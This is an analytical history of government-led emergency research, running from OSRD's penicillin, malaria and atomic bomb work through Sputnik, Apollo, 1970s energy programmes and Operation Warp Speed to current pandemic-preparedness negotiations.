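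From late 1941 the Committee on Medical Research brought Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle together. It showed them evidence that penicillin worked, passed information between them and negotiated antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate legally. It also organised the clinical trials. The companies supplied the drug, at first without charge, and hospitals received it free in return for detailed case reports on more than 10,000 patients. The War Production Board later helped 20 companies obtain materials and build plants.

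Treating one patient took about a million units of penicillin, so the output figures that Gross and Sampat collect convert easily into patients:

| Period | Monthly output | Patients it could treat |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 40 million units | 40 |
| December 1943 | 425 million units | 425 |
| June 1944 | 117.5 billion units | 117,500 |
| June 1945 | Nearly 650 billion units | Nearly 650,000 |

(They also write that by 1943 there was enough for Allied troops and civilians. On these figures that cannot be right, and 1944 at the earliest is more plausible.)

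The committee also paid for attempts to make penicillin synthetically, in case fermentation failed. Some companies received unpaid contracts, mainly to get them to exchange information. OSRD could require participants to license their patents to each other for a reasonable royalty. Synthesis did not succeed during the war, and the attempt may have slowed the successful effort to produce penicillin by fermentation. A cheap synthetic drug would have made fermentation plants worthless, and that risk allegedly discouraged companies from building them.

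The malaria programme had more conflict over disclosing information. More than 100 companies and institutions contributed to it, and it tested over 14,000 compounds in animals. Companies could submit compounds in confidence. The programme's leader, William Mansfield Clark, was protective of their secrets, while Bush wanted broader disclosure. The troops eventually took atabrine, a drug that had been on sale before the war.

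### The conditions for the crisis innovation model

Gross and Sampat call OSRD's methods a "crisis innovation model" and describe the conditions that suit it. The problem has to be urgent, meaning that losses will grow quickly if nobody contains it. Enough basic science must already exist, because there is no time to wait for more. James Conant, the chemist and Harvard president who ran the NDRC under Bush, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis. It also helps to have a customer that can describe what it needs and will use the result, as the military did.

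OSRD funded rival approaches when it did not know which would work, as with fission and malaria. Radar was more advanced, so OSRD could improve one line of equipment step by step. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, identify four choices that any such programme has to make: who sets priorities, how much to concentrate funding, who owns patents, and how much disruption of ordinary research to accept.

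OSRD had effectively unlimited money and a workforce with friends and relatives at the front, neither of which a peacetime programme would have. In *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023), Gross and Sampat argue that climate change is a poor fit for the OSRD model, because private firms and individuals would have to adopt the solutions and the global coordination required goes far beyond anything OSRD achieved. Bush himself warned against carrying wartime methods over into peacetime.

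The model also comes from a single agency, OSRD, on the winning side of a war, and people who worked for it wrote several of the main accounts. Gross and Sampat advise reading those accounts cautiously. Gross and Sampat's four detailed cases make OSRD's reasoning easy to follow, but they don't show how often the same methods would fail elsewhere.

### Three years from Einstein's letter to Groves

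The atomic bomb took much longer to organise than radar, although the fear behind it was older. The dates below come mainly from Gosling.

| Date | Event | What the government committed |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 1939 | Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that Germany might build a uranium bomb | An advisory committee under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards |
| February 1940 | Briggs's committee had asked for graphite and uranium oxide | $6,000 |
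| June 1940 | The NDRC took over the committee | Small university contracts |
| May and July 1941 | Two National Academy of Sciences reviews promised no early bomb | More research |
| July 1941 | Bush received a draft of the British MAUD report | A third review, with specific questions about a bomb |
| 9 October 1941 | Bush briefed Roosevelt | Research as fast as possible, but no production without his approval |
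| December 1941 | The United States entered the war | New programme chiefs and $400,000 for Lawrence's work |
| May 1942 | The project's scientific leaders could not identify the best production method | Plans for four methods at once |
| 17 September 1942 | The Army put Leslie Groves in charge | Within two days, a site in Tennessee and higher priority for materials |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approved full-scale plants | $500 million |

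Einstein had drafted his letter with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States. Persuading officials was slow, according to the Department of Energy's *Early Government Support*, and the Nuclear Museum's page of the same name (2014) finds no general sense of urgency in Briggs's committee. The president had therefore been warned almost two years earlier of the threat that later justified a $2 billion project, and in that time the government had formed a committee and issued some modest contracts.

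The technical case for a bomb became far more definite in the summer of 1941. The Academy's reviewers had thought a bomb possible at some uncertain date, "certainly not before 1945". The MAUD Committee, a group of scientists that the British government had set up in spring 1940, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily, would be enough for a bomb. It also estimated that the bomb could be ready in about two years and that an existing aircraft could carry it. The committee proposed obtaining the uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers that let the lighter form through slightly faster.

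The Academy's date was more accurate, since the first bomb exploded in July 1945. The British were about two years too optimistic and dismissed both plutonium and electromagnetic separation, which the Americans later used, but they offered a specific plan. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence to that plan and to the standing its writers had with Bush, Conant and Roosevelt. It adds that the British report also reminded the Americans that fission had been discovered in Berlin and that a large part of a leading institute there had been working on uranium since 1940. The plan made the German threat more frightening because evidence that Britain could build a bomb also suggested that Germany could.

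Conant had wanted to shelve uranium research for the rest of the war. In September 1941, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), he changed his mind: "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

Individuals also mattered. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist at the University of Birmingham, visited the United States in August 1941 to find out why the Americans had not responded to the British findings. He later recalled that Briggs had put the papers in a safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then lobbied Lawrence and others directly.

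Roosevelt gave his cautious approval two months before Pearl Harbor and replied in writing to the third review on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the attack. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes a project that by spring had a clear goal and plenty of money but too little time. Fear of Germany had first prompted discussion of a bomb, the British plan made one seem feasible, and entry into the war removed the limits on spending. The last two came so close together that it is unclear from the chronology how much each contributed.

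The Manhattan Project was still delayed after it had funding. Colonel James Marshall, the first Army officer in charge, moved cautiously and put off buying the Tennessee site while scientists pressed him to act. Nobody had the authority to settle disputes between the scientists and the Army. Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, then took command of the whole project, under a small committee with members from the Army, the Navy and the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

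He had the committee drop one method, the centrifuge, in November and skip the pilot-plant stage for the others. On 1 December he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant, although DuPont had warned him that success by 1945 was unlikely. The first nuclear chain reaction, on which the plant's design depended, took place in Chicago the next day.

Secrecy made such gambles easier. Gosling notes that Groves could ignore most peacetime political considerations as long as he had White House support. A director answering to several governments, each with its own legislature and national companies, would probably not have that freedom.

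### Refugee scientists and the British mission

Refugees from fascism did much of the early work on the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi had left Italy, and Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller came from Hungary. In 1940 Vannevar Bush excluded foreign-born scientists from the uranium committee for security reasons. After the MAUD report, he put Fermi in charge of theoretical studies.

The British calculations started with two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. As German-speaking aliens they could not work on radar, which was secret and urgent, so they had time to study fission, which officials considered less important. In March 1940 they calculated that a small amount of uranium-235 could explode. The government set up the MAUD Committee in response, but at first kept both men off it.

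About two dozen members of a British mission under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, later worked at Los Alamos. Peierls led a theoretical group there, and Frisch measured how much uranium a bomb would need. Gosling says British scientists went to every Manhattan Project facility, but this claim seems too broad, because British histories describe the plutonium plant at Hanford as closed to them. At Los Alamos, the British scientists worked in the same groups as Americans, so they learned far more than official reports would have told them.

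Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission to the Manhattan Project, passed what he learned there to the Soviet Union. The British had vouched for him, and the Americans had accepted their word. The security of any joint project with secrets depends on the weakest vetting among its members.

### The breakdown of exchange and the Quebec Agreement

After his meeting with Bush in October 1941, Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their atomic research or even conduct it jointly. British officials took months to respond. They believed they were ahead, and they worried about American security.

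By the summer of 1942 the Americans had the larger programme. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill in July that Britain's pioneering work was a dwindling asset. Britain now wanted a joint project, but Bush and Conant no longer saw much need for one. They also suspected commercial motives, because the British programme's director had come from Imperial Chemical Industries. In January 1943 Conant told the British that they would receive only information they could use during the war. Because Britain was not building full-scale plants, this restriction cut it off from most of the work.

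The correspondence in the State Department's *List of papers* shows Churchill asking Hopkins on 27 February to restore cooperation. He asked again on 20 March, and Hopkins assured him that a reply would come soon. The dispute lasted until July, when Churchill met Bush and the American secretary of war in London and disclaimed any commercial interest.

Churchill and Roosevelt signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. They justified cooperation as the fastest route to a bomb and agreed that duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources. They also agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. Churchill left it to the American president to decide what industrial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

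A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, supervised work under the Quebec Agreement. Canada did not sign the agreement, but a letter in the Churchill Archives Centre shows that Churchill sent the Canadian prime minister a copy of the signed text and told him that Roosevelt had accepted the suggestion of a Canadian member.

Scientists working on the same problem could exchange research fully. The Americans shared less about the design and operation of large plants, which was where they had invested the most. A State Department review quotes a provision for separate ad hoc arrangements in this area, which needed the committee's approval.

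Britain would probably have got better terms in 1941, when it still had knowledge that the Americans lacked. Every month of American research reduced the value of what Britain could offer. A country that hopes to contribute expertise instead of money has a reason to settle the terms early.

### The McMahon Act and the Baruch Plan

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. They recorded this in a secret memorandum that Congress did not know about.

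On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It put atomic energy under a civilian commission and prohibited sharing most nuclear information with any other country, including Britain. McMahon later said that he would have written it differently if he had known about the wartime agreements with Britain. Secrecy had let the two leaders reach those agreements quickly, but no legislature had committed to them.

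The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb and tested one in 1952. Veterans of Los Alamos were central to the work. Britain and the United States did not restore close cooperation on weapons until 1958, so for over a decade they duplicated research that they had agreed in 1943 to pool.

The United States was meanwhile proposing a much more ambitious plan to the United Nations. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published the plan in March 1946. A panel chaired by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of it. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own or manage uranium mines and dangerous plants everywhere, and license safer activities to national bodies.

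The authority would also do its own research, including on atomic explosives, as part of the control system. The panel thought that inspectors who knew less than the people they inspected would miss violations, and that good scientists would not want a job that was only policing. This research would have made the authority a joint laboratory with a monopoly on the most dangerous work.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan on 14 June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons first and working out controls afterwards, with the veto intact. The UN commission approved the American approach in December by ten votes to none,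 with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent.

Some historians blame Baruch's changes, and others doubt that Truman or Stalin would have accepted any version. The second view seems more convincing to me as an account of the outcome, though not of either leader's private thinking. Better drafting would not have removed the conflict over the order of steps. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb, and Baruch's order would have opened its territory to inspection while the Americans still had their bombs. Gromyko's order would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check anyone else.

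Hiroshima shocked governments about as much as any event has, and they all faced the same danger, yet the United States and the Soviet Union did not begin joint research. Chesterman credits the bombings with leading to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency opened only in 1957 and never had the ownership powers proposed in the 1946 plan.

### Germany's uranium project

Germany never began a large programme to build an atomic bomb, even though it had discovered fission, its army research office had taken over uranium work in September 1939, and it was soon fighting for its existence. Early in 1942, the army handed most of the work back to civilian research bodies. In June, the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who later wrote that the scientists had requested surprisingly small sums. The project continued as reactor research and had not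 achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by the end of the war.

Historians disagree about why Germany did not build an atomic bomb. Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War*, argued that Heisenberg had moral objections and deliberately discouraged the project. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Allied mission that investigated German nuclear research, blamed scientific mistakes and Nazi interference in science. Paul Lawrence Rose also emphasised error, arguing that Heisenberg greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needed.

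Recordings support parts of both accounts. In 1945 the British secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England. When they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima, several did not believe it, and Heisenberg at first greatly overestimated the uranium required. Within about a week he had explained the physics to his colleagues fairly accurately. Some of the others claimed they had not wanted to succeed, but by then they had an obvious reason to say so.

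Mark Walker gives more weight to the army's decision of early 1942. He argues that officials reasonably judged that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war. This explanation fits the dates best and doesn't depend on what Heisenberg privately wanted. The officials' judgement was also close to the American Academy's forecast of May 1941. Germany surrendered two months before the first atomic test, so the army was right for its own purposes.

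Germany's failure to mobilise was limited to one technology, since it built a very large programme around the V-2 rocket. An analyst who counted all military research would put Germany in a different cell of the table.

Gosling describes several other countries under acute pressure. France had done important early work before Germany occupied it in June 1940. Britain could not sustain a full programme while fighting for survival. Japan built several cyclotrons, but growing shortages kept its bomb research from being a high priority. The Soviet Union expanded its programme toward the end of the war and tested a bomb in 1949. Of these six countries, only the United States, which had an ocean on either side, completed a bomb during the war. Severe pressure can use up the people, materials and factories that a research programme needs.

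### Sequence, motive and the missing comparison

Dates can rule out some explanations. Pearl Harbor did not lead to the creation of the NDRC or the Radiation Laboratory, or to Roosevelt's decision to intensify atomic research, because all three came earlier. Letters can also establish motives. Conant's remark in 1941 and the refugees' warnings make it hard to doubt that fear of Germany drove the early bomb project.

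Motives may also change while a programme continues. The threat of a German bomb had started the Manhattan Project, but in late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, left Los Alamos because of this. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the project did not shrink. The United States was still fighting Japan, and the plants were almost ready.

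Historians cannot establish what would have happened without the war. Comparing the United States with Germany helps only a little, since they also differed in industry, exposure to bombing and treatment of Jewish scientists. Radar research had begun in several countries in peacetime, so some form of radar would have developed anyway, perhaps much later. The outcome for penicillin is less certain. Florey's group had purified the drug with little government help, and Merck or Pfizer might have learned to mass-produce it in peacetime. Nobody can tell from the wartime files whether that would have taken them three more years or fifteen.

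## Emergency research since 1945: Sputnik, the oil shock and COVID-19

Three emergencies after 1945 led the United States to spend heavily on research: the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the Arab oil embargo of October 1973 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Sputnik was a rival's achievement, the embargo caused a shortage in many rich countries at once, and the virus endangered everyone. The moon programme has a separate column below because it was prompted by a different event, the flight of the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin in April 1961.

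| | Sputnik, October 1957 | Gagarin, April 1961 | Oil embargo, October 1973 | COVID-19, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to new agency or money | About 4 months | About 4 months | About 8 months | About 2 months |
| Arrangement | New agencies and a law on education | Crash programme inside NASA | Merger of existing energy offices | Contracts with drug companies |
| Result | A civilian space programme and more graduate students | Moon landing in July 1969 | Efficient appliances, very little synthetic fuel | Authorised vaccine in 11 months |
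| What survived | Both agencies | A smaller NASA | An energy department with a much smaller research budget | The vaccine technology, but not the programme |

Different start or end dates could shift the delays by a month or two. The table also leaves out alarms that led to nothing, so it is more useful for comparing how fast the money came and how long it lasted.

### Sputnik and the new agencies

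Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957. President Eisenhower said publicly that it had not made him more worried about national security, but Congress and the newspapers were much more alarmed. In 1940, by contrast, a few insiders had felt the pressure before the public did. In both cases the pressure led to a new research agency within months.

The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to take charge of space and missile projects that the armed services were fighting over. Eisenhower wanted civilians to run the rest of the space programme and signed the law creating NASA in July. NASA opened on 1 October with about 8,000 staff, nearly all from an existing government body for aeronautics research. (The Congressional Research Service dates both Sputnik and NASA's opening a year too late.)

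ARPA lost most of its space work within about two years, so it moved into missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests and computing, where it paid for the network that later grew into the internet. The agency and its budget had outlasted the alarm over Sputnik.

The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed in September 1958, was meant to train more people. It provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Its main sponsors, Lister Hill and Carl Elliott of Alabama, had wanted federal aid for students before Sputnik, and the satellite gave them a defence argument for it.

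The National Defense Education Act of 1958 authorised 1,000 graduate fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. A fellowship could last three years, so most of the first holders finished after Kennedy had committed the country to a moon landing. NASA therefore had to start Apollo mainly with people who had trained before Sputnik.

### The decision to go to the moon, and the decline afterwards

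Eisenhower declined to fund a moon landing in December 1960. In March 1961 Kennedy gave NASA more money for large rockets but put off a decision on the Apollo spacecraft. Gagarin orbited the earth on 12 April, and five days later American-backed Cuban exiles began their failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy asked his vice president for a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". Kennedy proposed the moon landing to Congress on 25 May and had the first money by August.

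This is unusually good evidence for the weak form of the pressure claim, because Kennedy considered the same proposal in both March and May 1961. Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs invasion both happened between those dates, however, so their effects can't be separated.

Kennedy's advisers favoured the moon because a landing required a much larger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead would matter less. The goal was clear partly because they had chosen one that suited a race. According to Dreier, Kennedy told Congress that if the country was unwilling to bear the burden, it should decide that year not to go.

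In September 1963 Kennedy proposed at the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the moon together. Soviet leaders did not take up the offer, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing with any other country without congressional consent. Legislators who had funded the programme to beat the Soviet Union had little reason to share it.

NASA's spending fell from $5.9 billion in fiscal year 1966 to about $4.3 billion in 1969, the year of the Moon landing, and about $3.3 billion in 1975. Its share of the federal budget fell from 4.4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. The fall in spending before the landing is hard to interpret, because NASA had already paid for most of the development work and the government also needed money for the Vietnam War.

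Later events are stronger evidence of fading urgency. In 1970 NASA cancelled three planned landings, and President Nixon turned down proposals for a moon base and a flight to Mars. After its many robotic missions to the moon in the 1960s, NASA sent no more robotic spacecraft there for nearly two decades.

Nixon approved the space shuttle in 1972 without a comparable alarm. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, put its lifetime cost at $266 billion in 2023 dollars, compared with $177 billion for Apollo, using the same consumer price index for both. Shuttle spending was spread over about 40 years, so the yearly average was less than half of Apollo's. Large programmes could still start without a new shock, but they moved more slowly.

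NASA has survived, but Dreier puts its civil service at about 14,000 people in 2026, the fewest since before Kennedy's speech, after roughly one in five employees left in 2025.

### Energy research after 1973

Before the embargo, federal energy research dealt mostly with nuclear power. In June 1974 Congress passed a special appropriation of about $2.2 billion for energy research, and that autumn it merged most of the Atomic Energy Commission with other programmes to form the Energy Research and Development Administration. In 1977 President Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", and Congress merged the new agency and about 50 other offices into the Department of Energy.

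The Congressional Research Service figures show how brief the surge was. Of the $118 billion spent on energy technology between 1974 and 2008, in 2008 dollars, $40 billion fell in the six years from 1975 to 1980. The other 29 years therefore averaged:

($118bn − $40bn) ÷ 29 ≈ $2.7bn

That is well under half the $7 billion a year of the peak period.

In the Congressional Research Service report, Deborah Stine explains why energy research did less well than Apollo. Apollo had one goal, and anybody could see whether NASA had met it. Energy research was supposed to diversify supply, produce things companies could sell and protect the environment, and these aims often conflicted. For example, making liquid fuel from coal would reduce oil imports, but the process is dirty.

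NASA was also its own customer, so its Saturn rockets did not have to compete on price. A new energy source has to compete with existing fuels, whose prices can change during the research. The threat from the oil shock was mainly economic, so it could disappear without anyone solving the problem.

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support plants too risky for private companies. Its target was the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. By 1986 oil prices had fallen sharply, and plants that might have competed at 1980 prices no longer could. The corporation closed that year, far short of its target.

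Oil prices do not fully explain the changes in energy research budgets. The Reagan administration began cutting energy research in 1981, when oil was still expensive, because it thought companies should pay for commercial development. Falling prices then made the cuts easy to sustain. The change of government and the fading threat both reduced funding, but one national budget series is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

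The research was also more productive than the failure of synthetic fuel suggests. In 2001 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, estimated that about $7 billion of federal research on energy efficiency had produced about $30 billion in economic benefits. Most of the benefits came from better refrigerators, lighting components and window coatings. The 1970s programme has a poor reputation largely because of its big demonstration plants.

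In response to the oil shock, 16 countries founded the International Energy Agency in Paris in November 1974, thirteen months after the embargo began. France did not join until 1992. The members agreed to hold emergency stocks of oil and share supplies in a crisis. Research was a secondary task, which they organised as small federated programmes that each country could choose to join. About 40 of these programmes still exist. Governments kept their large research budgets under national control, as Japan did with its Sunshine Project on alternative energy.

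### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

Scientists in Shanghai published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, through an Australian colleague. Congress approved the first emergency money in early March. According to Gross and Sampat, the White House adviser Peter Navarro had already called on 9 February for a vaccine "Manhattan Project" that would pursue several candidates at once, with funding that could move between them. Operation Warp Speed, which started that spring, followed much the same plan. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021.

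New vaccines usually take ten years or more to develop. A company normally waits for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and builds a factory only when it expects to sell the product. Warp Speed overlapped these steps. It helped prepare sites for the final trials while companies were still applying to start the early ones, and it paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The government would lose the money it had spent on any candidate that failed.

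Warp Speed funded vaccine companies in two ways. Some contracts paid for trials and production capacity whether or not the vaccine worked, while others committed the government to buy a set number of doses at a set price if it did. Economists had previously proposed a purchase commitment open to any company with a working vaccine. Warp Speed's officials instead signed with particular companies, so they had to choose likely winners in advance.

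They reduced the risk by publicly backing six candidates, two for each of three technologies. The benefit of doing this is easy to calculate if each candidate has the same independent chance *p* of success:

Pr(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶

D'Souza and colleagues cite a success rate below 7 per cent for vaccines developed by sponsors outside industry. If each candidate has a 7 per cent chance of success, six give a 35 per cent chance of at least one success. At 30 per cent each, which may be fairer for candidates with promising early data, the chance is 88 per cent. These calculations assume that the candidates succeed or fail independently. The real odds were somewhat worse, because two vaccines with the same technology could fail for the same reason.

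American regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020 and eventually authorised four of the six. Issues in Science and Technology's *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed* attributes the speed partly to officials' willingness to suspend or ignore usual federal practice. Production was slower than development, and companies had delivered only 63 million doses by the end of January 2021 because they were short of factory capacity, supplies and workers.

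Such haste was worth paying for because delay was so expensive. One forecast put American losses from the pandemic at $16 trillion, or about $26 billion a day. At that rate, Warp Speed's $18 billion would pay for itself if it ended the pandemic 17 hours sooner. Few problems are this costly, and Institute for Progress' *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* argues that the model would fail a cost-benefit test for most others. When delay costs less, a government can try the most promising approach first and learn from it before paying for another.

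D'Souza and colleagues also cite an estimate that the vaccines prevented 235,000 American deaths in their first ten months. The effect of Warp Speed itself is smaller, since some of the vaccines would have arrived without it. Pfizer took no American government money for development, so the programme mainly gave it a guaranteed buyer.

### The research that was already there

The vaccines depended on research that long predated the pandemic. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions that cells use to make proteins, and scientists had been trying to turn it into medicines since around 1990. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed that chemically modifying mRNA kept it from triggering a damaging immune reaction. Other researchers found ways to deliver it into cells. After the MERS coronavirus appeared in 2012, scientists funded by the American government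 learned how to hold a coronavirus protein in the shape a vaccine needs.

Agencies created in response to earlier alarms had paid for some of this. ARPA, by then called DARPA, had funded work to show that vaccines made from genetic material could be developed quickly in an outbreak. Most of Warp Speed's money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress had created in 2006 to prepare for biological attacks and epidemics. BARDA had less than $3 billion to spend over the five years to 2018, but by April 2021 its COVID-19 contracts totalled $26.5 billion. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had spent about $4 billion on COVID-19 by then.

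The COVID-19 vaccine depended on 30 years of earlier research, which emergency funding could not have replaced in 2020. That funding paid for trials, factories and doses.

Warp Speed lasted less than a year. Its scientific head, Moncef Slaoui, left in February 2021, and D'Souza and colleagues say the program quickly turned into an ordinary bureaucracy that was slow to respond to new variants. They argue that people can't keep making the exceptions they make in an emergency. The wartime OSRD also fell apart once the pressure of the war lifted.

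### Wartime and pandemic research compared

Gross and Sampat find that Warp Speed resembled OSRD in funding rival approaches, building capacity early and putting speed first. They differed in breadth and coordination. OSRD worked on dozens of problems for one customer, the military. In the pandemic, schools, hospitals, employers and households all needed answers, and no American body was responsible for listing the important questions and assigning someone to each.

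Government money was also concentrated on vaccines, yet less than 1 per cent of the roughly $4 trillion that Congress had appropriated for the pandemic by March 2021 went to research on vaccines and treatments. Much of the other research started without central direction. Scientists worldwide wrote more than 130,000 articles on COVID-19 in little over a year, but they duplicated much of their work. For example, many separate trials tested the drug hydroxychloroquine and competed for the same patients.

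Britain's RECOVERY trial showed that coordinated research could be done at low cost. Peter Horby and Martin Landray at Oxford designed a single trial for the whole National Health Service, with short forms and few extra tests so that overworked doctors could take part. The initial grant was about £2 million, and the first patient enrolled in March 2020, nine days after they drafted the plan. Patients were randomly assigned to one of several existing drugs or to usual care, and the organisers could drop or add drugs as results came in.

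By June 2020, researchers on Britain's RECOVERY trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients, and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among others receiving oxygen. Dexamethasone did not benefit patients who needed no oxygen. A single health service with central records made the trial much easier to run. But the World Health Organization (WHO) enrolled more than 11,000 patients across 30 countries in a similar trial that year, so it was also possible to coordinate such a trial across separate health systems.

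### Why a shared hazard produced mainly national programmes

COVID-19 should have been a favourable case for joint research, since no country could gain by letting another's citizens fall ill. Gross and Sampat compare the publication of the virus's genome to the Tizard Mission of 1940. The resemblance is limited because Tizard brought secrets to one friendly government, while the genome was available to everyone. The Chinese government also did not make the decision to publish it. According to press reports, the authorities closed the Shanghai laboratory for "rectification" the day after publication.

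The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) was the closest thing to a joint vaccine programme. Several governments and charities had launched it in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to develop vaccines with no profitable market. CEPI announced funding for Moderna and two other groups within two weeks of the coronavirus genome's publication, but it had much less money than the national programmes that followed.

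In April 2020 the WHO, the European Commission, France and the Gates Foundation launched a wider partnership, the ACT Accelerator, to develop tests, treatments and vaccines and share them fairly. By autumn 2021 it had raised roughly half of what it said it needed. COVAX, its vaccine arm, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. Its funding had arrived late, rich countries had already reserved much of the early supply, and India had stopped exports from COVAX's largest supplier.

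The main reason is probably that knowledge and doses are different kinds of goods. A working vaccine design is a single-best-effort good, meaning that everyone can gain once the best attempt succeeds. Doses are scarce at first, and each one goes to one person. American contracts put the United States near the front of the queue. At $26 billion a day, getting vaccines a month earlier would be worth about $780 billion, more than 40 times Warp Speed's budget. Vaccination does not end a pandemic at once, but even a tenth of that sum would be enough to make a government buy doses for itself.

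This also explains what crossed borders. Governments and scientists shared genomes, trial results and trial designs fairly freely, and companies formed partnerships, such as Pfizer's with Germany's BioNTech. National governments kept tighter control over factories and early doses. European Union members did buy vaccines jointly, but they already had common institutions and a shared budget.

Rivalry was another obstacle. Warp Speed did not work with the Chinese or Russian vaccine programmes, and Russia named its vaccine Sputnik V. Yet Gross (2021) notes in his lecture slides that the American effort also had limited coordination with researchers in allied countries, so rivalry can't be the whole explanation.

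### Panic and neglect

Public health officials describe pandemic funding as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments pay for preparedness after an outbreak and lose interest as it fades. CEPI faced this problem while many countries were still reporting large numbers of COVID-19 infections. It asked for $3.5 billion for its next five years but received pledges of about $1.5 billion at a conference in March 2022.

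The independent Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World on the Edge* (2026) found that outbreaks were becoming more frequent and more damaging. According to Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO*, the board reported that health aid rose during COVID-19 and then fell back to levels last seen in 2009. Health aid also pays for much besides pandemics, so the fall is only a rough measure of neglect. The board also compared vaccine deliveries, which are a more direct measure. COVID-19 vaccines took 17 months to reach low-income countries, and mpox vaccines later took about two years.

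After an emergency, governments may forget the research they funded during it, but they may also turn against it. In August 2025 the American health department, whose leaders had come to oppose mRNA vaccines, began winding down 22 BARDA projects on them, worth nearly $500 million. Hindustan Times' *Frequent infectious disease outbreaks becoming more damaging* reports the monitoring board's finding that Ebola and COVID-19 both damaged trust in government, and that attacks on scientific institutions made the damage worse. The board's mandate ends in 2026.

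*Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that officials and drug company executives at the World Health Summit in October 2026 urged governments to treat preparedness as a matter of national security. BARDA's history suggests that this approach can attract money. It may also encourage each country to build its own stockpile and factories, as the response to COVID-19 did.

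The United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemics that month by 153 votes to three, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against. Cullinan (2026), in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, reports the declaration's estimate that preparedness funding falls short by $15 billion a year. The World Bank's Pandemic Fund, which governments created in 2022 to help fill such gaps, had raised only about $2 billion by 2023. A group of civil society organisations welcomed the declaration but found few measurable commitments in it. Under the draft text, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (United Nations, 2026), states "bear the primary responsibility" for their own people's health.

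The WHO Pandemic Agreement is the main attempt to agree binding rules before the next emergency. Governments started negotiating in 2021 and adopted the text in May 2025, but left the most difficult part to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations. As Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains, countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

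The dispute is about who may use the information and what they must give in return. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Poorer countries object that nobody could then identify which companies had used their data and make them meet their obligations. The United States, which spent more than any other country on COVID-19 vaccines, left the WHO in January 2026.

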